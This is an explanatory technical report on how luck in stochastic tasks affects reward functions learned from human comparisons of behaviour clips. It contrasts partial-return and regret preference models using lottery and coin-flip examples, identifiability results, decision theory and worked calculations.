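# Luck and chance outcomes in learning rewards from human comparisons

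## How rewards are learned from comparisons, and where chance enters

Reward learning from human comparisons trains an AI agent towards a goal that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and choose the better one. A learning algorithm then fits a reward function to those choices. This function assigns a number, the reward, to every step of behaviour, and the agent trains to collect as much reward as it can. The method is one form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies also use to tune chatbots. The usual version assumes that people tend to prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward.

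That assumption becomes doubtful when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 dollars and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 1,000 dollars. It pays back 1 dollar on average, so buying it is a bad decision for anyone who only wants money. Now suppose a rater compares two clips, one of a man who buys a ticket and wins, and one of a man who doesn't buy a ticket. The buyer had the better outcome but made the worse decision, so a rater could reasonably choose either clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a lottery ticket to show that the standard assumption can favour a poor action that happened to end well.

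### States, actions and values

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, arrives in a next state $s'$ and receives a reward $r(s,a,s')$. The transition is deterministic if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, and stochastic if the next state is drawn at random. Luck enters through stochastic transitions. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in expected total reward from any state.

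A segment is a short stretch of behaviour consisting of $n$ actions and the $n+1$ states before, between and after them. It contains no reward values, so the rater sees only what the agent did and what happened.

Two further quantities do most of the work below. The optimal value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the total future reward an agent can expect from $s$ if it makes every later choice optimally. The optimal value of an action, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the same expectation with the first action fixed:

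$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a,s') + V^*(s')\,\big]$$

The average runs over the next states that might follow. For the man at the kiosk, walking past is worth 0 and buying is worth $-2 + 1{,}000/1{,}000 = -1$. The value of standing at the kiosk is the better of the two, so it is 0. (Rewards here count equally whenever they arrive. Many papers discount later ones, which complicates the formulas without changing the point.)

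### From labels to a policy

The summed-reward version of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots. Raters watched two clips of one to two seconds each and typically answered within three to five seconds. They could pick either clip, call the two equal, or say they could not compare them, in which case the pair was thrown out. Each remaining answer became a triple of the two segments, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and a label $\mu$ that puts weight 1 on the chosen clip, or one half on each for a tie.

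To learn from such triples the algorithm needs a preference model, a formula that turns a reward function into a probability that the rater picks one clip over the other. The standard choice is the logistic curve applied to the difference between two scores:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\text{score}(\sigma_1) - \text{score}(\sigma_2)]}}$$

When two options have equal scores, the model gives each a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a probability of about 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 about 95 per cent. Christiano and colleagues, who score a clip by summing its rewards, compare the model to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

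Fitting then means choosing the reward function $\hat r$ under which the recorded answers were least surprising. The measure of surprise is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu)} \big[\,\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\,\big]$$

If the rater chose a clip that the current $\hat r$ gave a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, that answer adds 0.31 to the loss. If $\hat r$ had given it a 27 per cent chance, the answer would add 1.31. Training adjusts $\hat r$, a neural network, to minimise the total loss. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves a policy against the predicted rewards, and new clips of the improved policy's behaviour go to the raters. In the 2017 experiments these processes ran at the same time, with 700 human answers for a typical robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game.

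The loss doesn't specify what goes into the score. Knox and colleagues emphasise that the algorithms they compare all minimise the same loss and differ only in how they calculate the preference probability. The dispute over luck is therefore about what the score should include.

The procedure already allows for randomness in raters' answers, but not for luck in the task. The logistic curve accounts for inconsistent raters, and Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random, because people still make mistakes when the difference between two clips is obvious. Even a rater who never makes mistakes sees only one of the outcomes that could have followed the action. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, point out this gap in robot navigation, where pedestrians are unpredictable. They ran each robot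 action 50 times in simulation and compared whole distributions of results, though only with artificial raters.

The 2017 paper also assumed the outcome reading in some of its tests. Besides human raters, it used a synthetic rater, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Its labels are useful for checking whether the learning method works, but they can't show whether people judge clips the same way.

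Nine years later, the assumption is still the default. In *SP3O*, a paper on training policies without a separate reward model, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) note that most of the literature relies on it, but they object that people also weigh the situation in which a clip ends. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues also call it the most common model and say its simplicity keeps it attractive.

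### Three scores for a segment

Partial return is the standard score, the sum of the rewards received within the segment:

$$\text{partial return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The sum ignores where the segment began and what it led to. Knox and colleagues illustrate this weakness with two clips of a car. In one, the car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the sum in the second clip and the crash in the first happens after the clip ends. This problem can arise even in a fully predictable world, so it is separate from the problem of luck that this report covers.

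Regret is the expected reward that the agent gave up through its choices:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \big[\,V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\,\big]$$

Each term in the regret compares the best available action with the one the agent took. An optimal action adds nothing, and a poor one adds the expected return it loses relative to the best action. The actual outcome doesn't affect the term, because $Q^*$ already averages over all possible outcomes. Lower regret is better, so a preference model based on regret uses negative regret as the score.

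Change in expected return compares the agent's prospects at the end of the segment, plus whatever it earned on the way, with its prospects at the start:

$$\text{change in expected return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$$

For example, in a small grid world with no randomness, every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. One agent takes two steps towards the goal, and another takes two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because it wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. Their changes in expected return are 0 and −4, the negatives of their regrets.

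Both of the richer scores require more of the rater than partial return does. Regret assumes that the rater can recognise good play, but Assmus and colleagues object that the rater may not know the optimal policy. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that if the rater has false beliefs about how the environment works, a learner that interprets the answers as regret can infer a goal the rater does not have. They prefer partial return plus the rater's own estimate, accurate or not, of the end state's value. Assmus and colleagues similarly use the expected future performance of the policy being shown. Both repairs are sensible, but luck still affects the judgment, because an agent that reaches a good position by chance gets a higher score under either.

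### The luck identity

The gap between regret and change in expected return has an exact form. Define the luck in one step as what the agent got, including its new prospects, minus what it could expect when it acted:

$$\text{luck}_t = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$$

Now subtract the regret of the same step, $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$. The two $Q^*$ terms cancel:

$$\text{luck}_t - \text{regret}_t = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

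Add this up over the segment. Every intermediate state value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the last and the first survive, and the right-hand side becomes the change in expected return. Hence:

$$\text{change in expected return}(\sigma) = \text{luck}(\sigma) - \text{regret}(\sigma)$$

If transitions are deterministic, only one next state is possible at each step, so every luck term is zero and the two scores rank all segments identically. In a stochastic task, the scores differ only by luck. For a pair of segments, switching the preference model from regret to change in expected return adds $\text{luck}(\sigma_1) - \text{luck}(\sigma_2)$ to the input of the logistic function, so both models make the same prediction when the segments are equally lucky.

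The luck term averages to zero for every state and action, because $Q^*$ is by definition the average of $r + V^*(s')$. This holds whether the policy that chose the action was good or bad, but not for clips that somebody picked because they ended well.

Knox and colleagues reached the same expression by starting instead from the formula for deterministic tasks. They noticed that under random transitions this formula could score an optimal segment worse than a suboptimal one, which defeats the purpose of measuring regret, and they fixed this by correcting for the luck in each step. They also remarked that the uncorrected formula seems to fit raters who judge by observed outcomes. For a while both formulas were called regret. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that the regret model can account for preferences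 over outcomes or over decisions, depending on the formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later gave the outcome version its own name. The human comparisons in the 2022 paper cannot show whether people judge decisions or outcomes, because they came from a deterministic delivery game, but they can still count against partial return.

The idea of subtracting luck is older than this literature. In *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006) wanted to identify the better poker player from fewer hands. In one example, Alice holds a pair of jacks, Bob catches two more sixes on the board, and Alice loses nine small bets although she arguably played better. They replace the effect of each card with its expected effect. They proved that these corrections average zero if the card probabilities are right, even when the estimate of a position's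 value is poor, though a good estimate makes the result less noisy. Over 70,000 hands of a program playing itself, the corrections reduced the standard deviation from 4.9 to 2.1 small bets per hand. Judging by winnings alone would have taken 5.7 times as many hands to reach the same accuracy.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derive a closely related identity for reinforcement learning in general. They treat the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary player called nature, and split the return of a whole run into the average return from the starting state, the effect of the agent's actions, and the effect of nature's moves, which is the luck term. They discount future rewards and use the values of whichever policy is being studied rather than those of the optimal policy. The cancellation works in the same way, but it requires the luck term when transitions are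 random.

### The ticket, scored

We can now apply all the formulas to the lottery ticket. The starting value is 0, buying is worth −1, and the remaining value is 0 once the winner has collected the prize or the ticket has lost. In the last row, the clip stops after the winning draw but before the winner collects the money.

| Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret | Luck |
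|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks past | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys and wins | 998 | 998 | 1 | 999 |
| Buys and loses | −2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Buys and wins, clip ends before payout | −2 | 998 | 1 | 999 |

The identity holds in each row: $998 = 999 - 1$, and $-2 = -1 - 1$. Luck averages $0.001 \times 999 + 0.999 \times (-1) = 0$, as it should.

With one unit of reward per dollar, a rater who follows regret prefers the man who walks past to either buyer about 73 per cent of the time, and is indifferent between the two buyers. A rater who follows partial return almost always prefers the winner to the other two, and prefers walking past to losing about 88 per cent of the time. Both judgments are reasonable, because winning is better than losing and buying was a mistake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the two judgments together contain more information than either alone.

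The variant in the last row shows that judging outcomes by partial return differs from judging them by change in expected return. Partial return counts luck only if the resulting reward arrives within the clip. If the clip ends after the winning number appears but before the reward arrives, the winner and the loser have the same partial return, although a rater who saw the number would hardly call them equal. With clips of one or two seconds, partial return may miss a good deal of luck in this way. The form of the reward function also affects when luck counts. In the 2017 setup, reward depends on the current observation and action, not on the next state, so a random result can affect the sum only from the step at which it becomes visible.

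All three scores value a gamble at its average. A rater who dislikes or enjoys risk would depart from all three for reasons unrelated to outcome judgment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately leave risk attitudes aside.

### What the evidence has to settle

Comparisons of outcomes can lack the information needed to find the right policy. Suppose someone can buy a lottery ticket or walk past. Winning is better than walking past, and walking past is better than losing, whatever the size of the prize, yet a large enough prize would make the ticket a good buy. Knox and colleagues proved that when raters never err, comparisons by partial return can leave the optimal policy undetermined for this sort of reason.

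Whether chance distorts a reward fitted to ordinary, noisy labels depends on which clips the raters see and how strongly a single surprising answer affects the fit. If clips are shown in their natural proportion, there are 999 losing tickets for every winner, so one clip of a win may do little harm.

Knox and colleagues suspected that raters can judge either way, and that training or the wording of the question can push them toward one or the other. Psychologists have long studied outcome bias, the habit of rating the same decision more highly because it turned out well, but mostly in people judging other people's choices rather than in raters comparing two-second clips of a simulated robot.

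## A coin-flip example in which comparisons of outcomes cannot settle the right action

An agent chooses once between two actions, and then the task ends. The safe action always gives a reward of 0. The risky action depends on a fair coin flip, and gives a reward of $r_{\text{win}}$ for a win and −10 for a loss. Knox and colleagues use this problem in their proof about noiseless comparisons, which come from raters who never err.

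The right choice depends on the size of the prize. On average the gamble is worth

$$Q^*(s_0,\text{risk}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,r_{\text{win}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(-10) = \frac{r_{\text{win}}-10}{2}$$

The gamble is worth 0.5 if the prize is 11, so the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. If the prize is 10, the two actions are equally good.

### One ranking for two different problems

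Only three segments are possible: the agent gambles and wins, plays safe, or gambles and loses. When the prize is 11, their partial returns are 11, 0 and −10, so a rater who always prefers the segment with the higher partial return ranks them in that order. The ranking is the same for a prize of 9 or any other positive amount.

Suppose the true prize is 11 and the learner considers a reward function that sets it to 9. Under that function, the noiseless preference model assigns probability 1 to every choice the rater made, so each choice adds $-\log 1 = 0$ to the loss. No reward function can fit better, and more labels only repeat the same three comparisons. An agent trained on the wrong reward plays safe and gives up half a point on average each time. This shortfall is small only because 11 is close to the break-even prize. A true prize of 1,000 would produce the same labels, but playing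 safe would then give up 495 points on average.

Fitting the usual logistic formula to these labels doesn't help either. Doubling all the rewards lowers the training loss whether the prize starts at 9 or at 11, so the training loss never reaches a minimum. The prize's learned size relative to the loss of 10 then depends on the training procedure, because the labels don't determine it.

This shows that the model isn't identifiable. Knox and colleagues define identifiability using a hypothetical dataset in which every possible pair of equally long segments appears infinitely often and the preference model itself generates the labels. The model is identifiable if every reward function that minimises the loss on such data has the same optimal policies as the true one. This must hold in every task and for every segment length, so one counterexample is enough to disprove it.

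### The same clips judged by regret

The table gives all the scores from the previous section for both prizes.

| Prize | Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Gambles and wins | 11 | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 11 | Plays safe | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 11 | Gambles and loses | −10 | −10.5 | 0 | −10.5 |
| 9 | Gambles and wins | 9 | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
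| 9 | Plays safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | Gambles and loses | −10 | −10 | 0.5 | −9.5 |

A rater who judges by regret rates the winning and losing clips equally, because the same decision led to both. This rater prefers either gambling clip to the safe clip if the prize is 11, and the reverse if it is 9. The learner can therefore infer whether the prize is above or below 10 from one comparison between a safe clip and a gambling clip, even if the gamble lost. If the prize is exactly 10, all three clips tie because the two choices are equally good.

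Change in expected return ranks the segments in the same order as partial return. All three segments start in the same state and end in states where nothing more can happen, so the two value terms add the same constant to each score. The differences between scores are therefore the same under both models, so their noisy, logistic versions also make the same predictions here. Knox and colleagues, who call this score deterministic regret, acknowledge that it shares partial return's weakness in stochastic tasks. Counting the start and end states helps with the car that is about to hit a wall, but not with the coin, where luck changes the score by about 10 points and the quality of the decision changes it by half a point.

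### Why regret labels determine the optimal policy

Knox and colleagues also prove that the regret model is identifiable in every task, with or without chance. The proof assumes only that the model gives the segment with less regret a probability above one half of being preferred, and gives tied segments exactly one half. Both the logistic and noiseless versions meet these conditions.

The proof assumes unlimited data, so a reward function that minimises the loss must reproduce every preference probability. Those probabilities rank all segments by regret. The learned and true rewards therefore rank the segments identically.

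Regret also can't fall below zero, and it equals zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal. Every state has at least one optimal action, so some segments have zero regret, and these tie for first place in the order. Because the data contain every possible segment, each optimal action in each state appears in at least one first-place segment. These segments therefore determine which actions are optimal in each state, and hence the optimal policies. The true and learned rewards have the same first-place segments, so they have the same optimal policies.

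The argument fails for partial return at the step about which segment ranks first. In the coin-flip problem, the winning segment always has the highest sum of rewards, whether or not gambling was a good idea.

Besides unlimited data, the theorem assumes that the labels come from regret, that the learner can pick any reward function, and that it calculates regret exactly, which requires the true transition probabilities. In their experiments, Knox and colleagues approximate regret instead.

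### Rankings and lotteries

Economists faced the same obstacle long before reward learning existed. A ranking of outcomes supports only an ordinal utility function, meaning that any numbers in the right order represent it equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows with an example that averages of such numbers are unreliable. One even gamble has outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but gives the second gamble the higher average, 5 against 3. Likewise, replacing the coin flip's prize of 11 with one of 9 changes which action has the higher average without changing the order of the outcomes.

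A cardinal utility function also fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed to measure those gaps with lotteries. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We then ask what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, would be exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If the answer is three quarters, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

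We can measure the prize in the coin-flip problem the same way. Keep the loss at −10 and the safe payment at 0, and vary the chance $p$ of winning until the rater has no preference between gambling and playing safe. At that point $p\,r_{\text{win}} = 10(1-p)$, so

$$r_{\text{win}} = \frac{10\,(1-p)}{p}$$

A rater who is indifferent between taking and declining the bet at a 47.6 per cent chance of winning values the prize at 11, while one who is indifferent at 52.6 per cent values it at 9. Both rank the three outcomes identically, but if the coin is fair, the first would take the bet and the second would decline it.

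Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's choices between lotteries maximise expected utility, for some utility function, exactly when they meet four conditions. The person can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and the comparisons never run in a circle (transitivity). For any outcome between a better and a worse one, some mixture of those two is exactly as good (continuity). Mixing the same third outcome into both lotteries, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better (independence). These conditions determine the utilities except for the choice of zero point and unit.

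Knox and colleagues connect this theory to their two models. Partial return gives preferences over outcomes, so it supports only an ordinal utility. Regret scores an action by everything that could have followed, so it gives preferences over lotteries, and Knox and colleagues conclude that it can reveal a cardinal utility. That conclusion is somewhat too strong for the coin flip. Noiseless regret labels show whether the prize is above 10, which is enough to choose the right action, but they are the same for a prize of 11 and a prize of 1,000.

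### Comparing distributions instead of single clips

If lotteries supply the missing information, a designer could show raters lotteries. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what various kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward, even in unlimited supply. For noiseless comparisons of segments, this depends on the task. In the best case, the learner can recover all rewards up to a common scale. In the worst case, the data allow any change that keeps the rewards of individual steps in order and leaves zero at zero, such as turning 11 into 9. Most of the other data sources they study are good enough for finding an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but noiseless comparisons are a notable exception.

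Skalse and colleagues then consider a rater who compares two probability distributions over whole trajectories and prefers the one with the higher expected return. In the coin-flip problem, the rater would compare the safe result with an even mixture of wins and losses, and a single answer would show which action is right. They prove that, in general, such comparisons determine the rewards except for a few changes that don't affect which policy does best from the start. One can multiply all rewards by a positive constant, or alter the rewards of steps the agent can never reach. One can also assign a bonus to every state, the same for all starting states, and add to each step the discounted bonus of the state it leads to minus the bonus of the state it leaves. These bonuses cancel along a trajectory much as the state values did in the luck identity, so every trajectory gains or loses the same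 amount.

People may not always be able to supply such labels. Marklund and Van Roy rule it out for lotteries over endless trajectories, which contain too much data for anyone to process. A short description of a gamble with two results is much easier to judge, and people have long answered such questions for economists, but their answers don't always fit the theory. In a well-known example by Maurice Allais, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people choose between 2,400 dollars for certain and a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 dollars, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 dollars, and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. Offered a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 dollars or a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, many of the same people choose the 2,500. The second problem only removes a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 dollars from both options, so this pair of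 choices violates independence. No reward function that values lotteries at their average reward can reproduce both choices.

A more practical option is to show a sample of results from each action. In Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, the rater sees two batches of trajectories and picks the batch with the higher average reward. Batches of two are already enough for our coin. If one gamble in the batch wins and the other loses, the total is 1 with a prize of 11 and −1 with a prize of 9, while two safe choices total 0. The gambling batch therefore beats the safe batch 75 per cent of the time in the first case and 25 per cent in the second. (Batches of three would be useless. Two wins out of three beat playing safe at either prize, and one win out of three doesn't.)

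Batches must be far larger when high rewards are rare. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1, and the other gives a large reward $D$ with probability $1/D$ and otherwise slightly less than 1. If $D$ is 100 and the usual reward is 0.9, the risky action averages about 1.89 but loses 99 out of 100 comparisons between single clips. It wins more than half of the comparisons only if the rater judges at least 69 of its clips at a time. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging batches should not be much harder than judging single trajectories as long as the batches stay reasonably small, but they assume a perfect rater and did not test batch comparisons with people.

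The closest evidence from human raters comes from *Promptable Behaviors* (2023), in which people compared groups of trajectories. This was 17.8 per cent more effective than pairwise comparison. The groups illustrated different priorities, such as safety or short routes. Raters did not have to average over good and bad luck, which is the difficult part of the coin-flip example.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, add a formal version in which the rater says which of two policies has the higher expected return. They track which rewards remain possible after each label. Outcome labels rule out no positive prize, whereas a single label in favour of the gambling policy rules out all prizes below 10. If nobody can provide that label, they recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss over the remaining rewards. For example,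 if we know only that the prize is positive and at most 11, playing safe could lose at most 0.5 in expected return and gambling could lose almost 5, so the safe action has the smaller worst-case loss of the two actions.

One could also ask raters directly how much better one result is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove for language models that no algorithm given only which of two responses is better can always find the most preferred model. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another improves the style of its answers on two, so the second wins more comparisons. As in the coin flip, the comparisons leave out how large each difference is, with prompts in place of chance outcomes. For each of more than 25,000 pairs of responses, they asked five raters how much they would pay for the better one, which took roughly 6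 to 10 per cent longer than a plain choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on choices alone. This test favours the model trained on amounts, because amounts were what it had to predict, and the raters never actually paid, but the result suggests that people can give usable answers about size. In the coin-flip problem, two such amounts would show whether the gap between winning and playing safe is larger than the gap between playing safe and losing.

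### How far the argument reaches

The impossibility result holds only if raters always choose the segment with the higher sum, even when the difference is tiny. Real raters make mistakes, and if they make more when the two sums are close, their error rates carry information about the sizes of the gaps.

It also needs a task in which no clip contains both a win and a loss. If the agent returned to the start and played again, a two-round clip could include one of each, with a sum of 1 or −1, and comparing it with two safe rounds would reveal which action is better. Noiseless partial return therefore fails in some stochastic tasks and succeeds in others. It can also fail without chance, as Knox and colleagues show in a second proof. Suppose an agent can either quit and lose 10 points or take a detour of two steps that each lose the same number of points. Comparing one-step clips shows that a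 detour step loses fewer points than quitting, but the detour is worth taking if each step loses 4 points and not if each loses 6. The underlying problem is that rankings omit magnitudes. Chance is a common reason why magnitudes matter, because an average depends on them.

The positive result for regret requires a rater who knows that the coin is fair and has already worked out whether the gamble is worth taking. The label only passes that answer on to the learner. Knox and colleagues compare this requirement to the common assumption in imitation learning that people can demonstrate optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, and they expect it to hold less well where raters have less expertise. Marklund and Van Roy's warning about false beliefs also applies here. A rater who thought the coin won only 45 per cent of the time would reject the gamble with a prize of 11, and the learner would wrongly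 infer that the prize was below 10.

Even perfect regret labels can miss an error that outcome labels would reveal. Suppose a reward function reverses the payoffs, giving −10 for the winning side and 11 for the losing side. The gamble is still worth 0.5 on average, so every regret stays the same and no number of regret labels can rule this function out. The error does no harm while the coin is fair. But if the agent later meets a coin that wins 90 per cent of the time, the gamble is truly worth 8.9, while the reversed function values it at −7.9, so the agent refuses to play. A single comparison between a winning clip and a losing one, judged by outcome, would have exposed the error. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when rewards depend on where a step leads, data that depend on the reward only through the optimal values of actions can leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained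 wherever the odds change.

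## When lucky segments distort the learned reward and when they do not

A rater who prefers a winning lottery ticket to no ticket is right about the outcome, and the usual method can learn a useful reward function from that answer. The reward function only has to express how good each result is, because the agent experiences the odds later, during training. Suppose the learned rewards match the ticket's true results, 998 for a win and −2 for a loss. An agent that keeps buying tickets then loses 1 dollar per ticket on average, so it learns not to buy them. The rater's preference for the winning clip therefore does no harm, even though not buying was the better decision.

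Theory supports this defence if the noisy labels follow a logistic-type model of total reward. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a learner that runs two policies, collects one trajectory from each and receives a noisy label for the pair. Under such a model, the learner can find a nearly optimal policy, with the same guarantee on the amount of data as a learner that observes the total rewards. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) explain why in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. If raters with the same values judge each pair many times, the learner can infer the gap in value between the two options from the share of answers favouring each. The coin-flip proof doesn't apply here, because it requires raters who never err.

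The defence works only if the reward function takes the result of an action as an input and the rewards have the right size, not just the right order. Ordinary datasets and reward models often fail to meet one of these requirements. The calculations below are original unless a paper is cited. They use the logistic formula on the same scale as before, where a segment with a lead of 1 wins 73 per cent of labels.

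### Unanimous labels hide the size of a loss

The worse of two clips wins about one label in 8,100 when their rewards differ by 9 units, and practically never when they differ by 100. A few thousand labels will usually be unanimous in both cases, so the learner can't distinguish a difference of 9 from one of 100.

In the coin-flip problem, distinguishing a prize of 9 from a prize of 11 can take a lot of data. Against the safe action, a win worth 9 loses one label in 8,100, and a win worth 11 loses one in 59,900. If the prize is 9 and all 5,500 labels of a 2017 Atari experiment are used on this one comparison, there is still a 51 per cent chance that every label favours the win. Careless mistakes increase the amount of data needed. If 10 per cent of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the win loses slightly more than 5 per cent of labels at either prize. It would then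 take about 20 million comparisons for the difference between the two prizes' loss rates to reach two standard errors.

When labels are unanimous, the training procedure determines how large the learned gap becomes. Suppose a bet wins 1 with a 90 per cent chance and loses 100 with a 10 per cent chance. Its expected value is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, so the agent should refuse it. Suppose also that training adds a penalty of half the squared gap to the total training loss, a common way to keep learned values small. After 100 unanimous labels against the losing clip, the learned size of the bet's loss is about 3.4. After 10,000 labels it is about 7.2, and it would be almost the same if the true loss were 9. The agent takes the bet after either number of labels, because the bet looks attractive until the learned loss exceeds 9. This happens even though the reward function includes the result and ranks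 all the results correctly.

Whitfill and Slocum make the same objection for language models. Raters will almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling error to one with it, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice. The logistic formula (the Bradley-Terry model) then treats both improvements as equally important. Repeating each comparison might reveal smaller differences, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses. When they asked raters for amounts of money instead, the amounts clustered more tightly than the logistic curve implies.

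Many experiments exclude even the informative mistakes by using a rater that never errs. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) notes that most earlier work of its kind used such a rater, a "scripted teacher", like the synthetic rater in the 2017 paper. With such a rater, even a small gap is as uninformative as a gap of 100.

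The problem can be milder if the dataset includes results between the extremes, or if raters are inconsistent. If there are clips with totals of 0, −1, −2 and so on down to −9, raters prefer the worse of two neighbouring clips 27 per cent of the time, and the learner can add up the small gaps. If a clip needed a lead of 10 rather than 1 to be preferred 73 per cent of the time, about 500 comparisons between winning and playing safe would be enough to distinguish a prize of 11 from a prize of 9. But disasters often lack intermediate results, and raters are unlikely to judge disasters inconsistently.

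### Reward functions that leave out the result

Many systems fail the second requirement by design. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that reward models usually take the agent's observations and actions as inputs. When a clip shows a single action and its result, such a model gives a win and a loss the same score if both followed the same action in the same state.

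We can work out what this model learns from unlimited labels. Let $d$ be the learned score of the gamble minus that of the safe action, and let $\bar p$ be the share of labels the gamble wins, averaged over its possible results. Write $\sigma$ for the logistic curve. The average loss per label is

$$-\bar p \,\log \sigma(d) - (1-\bar p)\,\log \sigma(-d)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(d) - \bar p$, so the loss is smallest where $\sigma(d) = \bar p$. Hence

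$$d = \log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}, \qquad \bar p = \sum_i P(\text{result}_i)\;\sigma(\text{result}_i - \text{safe reward})$$

The learned difference is the log-odds of the average win rate, not the average reward. The logistic curve maps each result to a value between 0 and 1 before the results are averaged, so an enormous loss counts hardly more than a moderate one.

The table applies this formula to four gambles, each compared with a safe reward of 0. These are original calculations, not experimental results.

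| Gamble | True average | Share of labels won | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 1 (90%) or loses 100 (10%) | −9.1 | 65.8% | +0.65 |
| Loses 1 (90%) or wins 100 (10%) | +9.1 | 34.2% | −0.65 |
| 2-dollar ticket, 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 dollars | −1 | 12.0% | −1.99 |
| 2-dollar ticket, 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 dollars | +8 | 12.0% | −1.99 |

In the first row, the gamble wins 73.1 per cent of labels when it succeeds and practically none when it fails, so it wins 0.9 × 0.731 = 65.8 per cent overall. As a result, the agent accepts a bet it should refuse. The learned score stays positive until the chance of disaster reaches 32 per cent, however bad the disaster is. The second row reverses the gains and losses, and the agent refuses a bet it should accept. The error can therefore favour gambling if the rare result is bad, or caution if it is good.

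The lottery ticket, the standard example of the problem, is harmless here. Losing tickets are so common that the learned score is negative, and the agent correctly doesn't buy. The same score makes it refuse the better ticket in the last row, which is worth 8 dollars more than it costs. When clips appear in their natural proportions, rare wins have too little influence, whereas the usual worry is that a lucky clip will make a bad gamble look good.

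### When luck leaves the ranking intact

The log-odds formula is a special case of a more general result. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects the rater's answer but isn't an input to the reward model. Its examples include the rater's identity, the rater's mistakes and facts only the rater can observe. A chance result that appears in the clip but not in the model's input also fits the definition.

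If the learner compares randomly chosen pairs of options, the fitted scores provably rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another. An option's Borda count also equals its percentile among all options, averaged over the hidden context. A result far ahead of the rest gets a percentile near 100 whether it leads by 10 or by 1,000, so extreme results tend to get too little weight.

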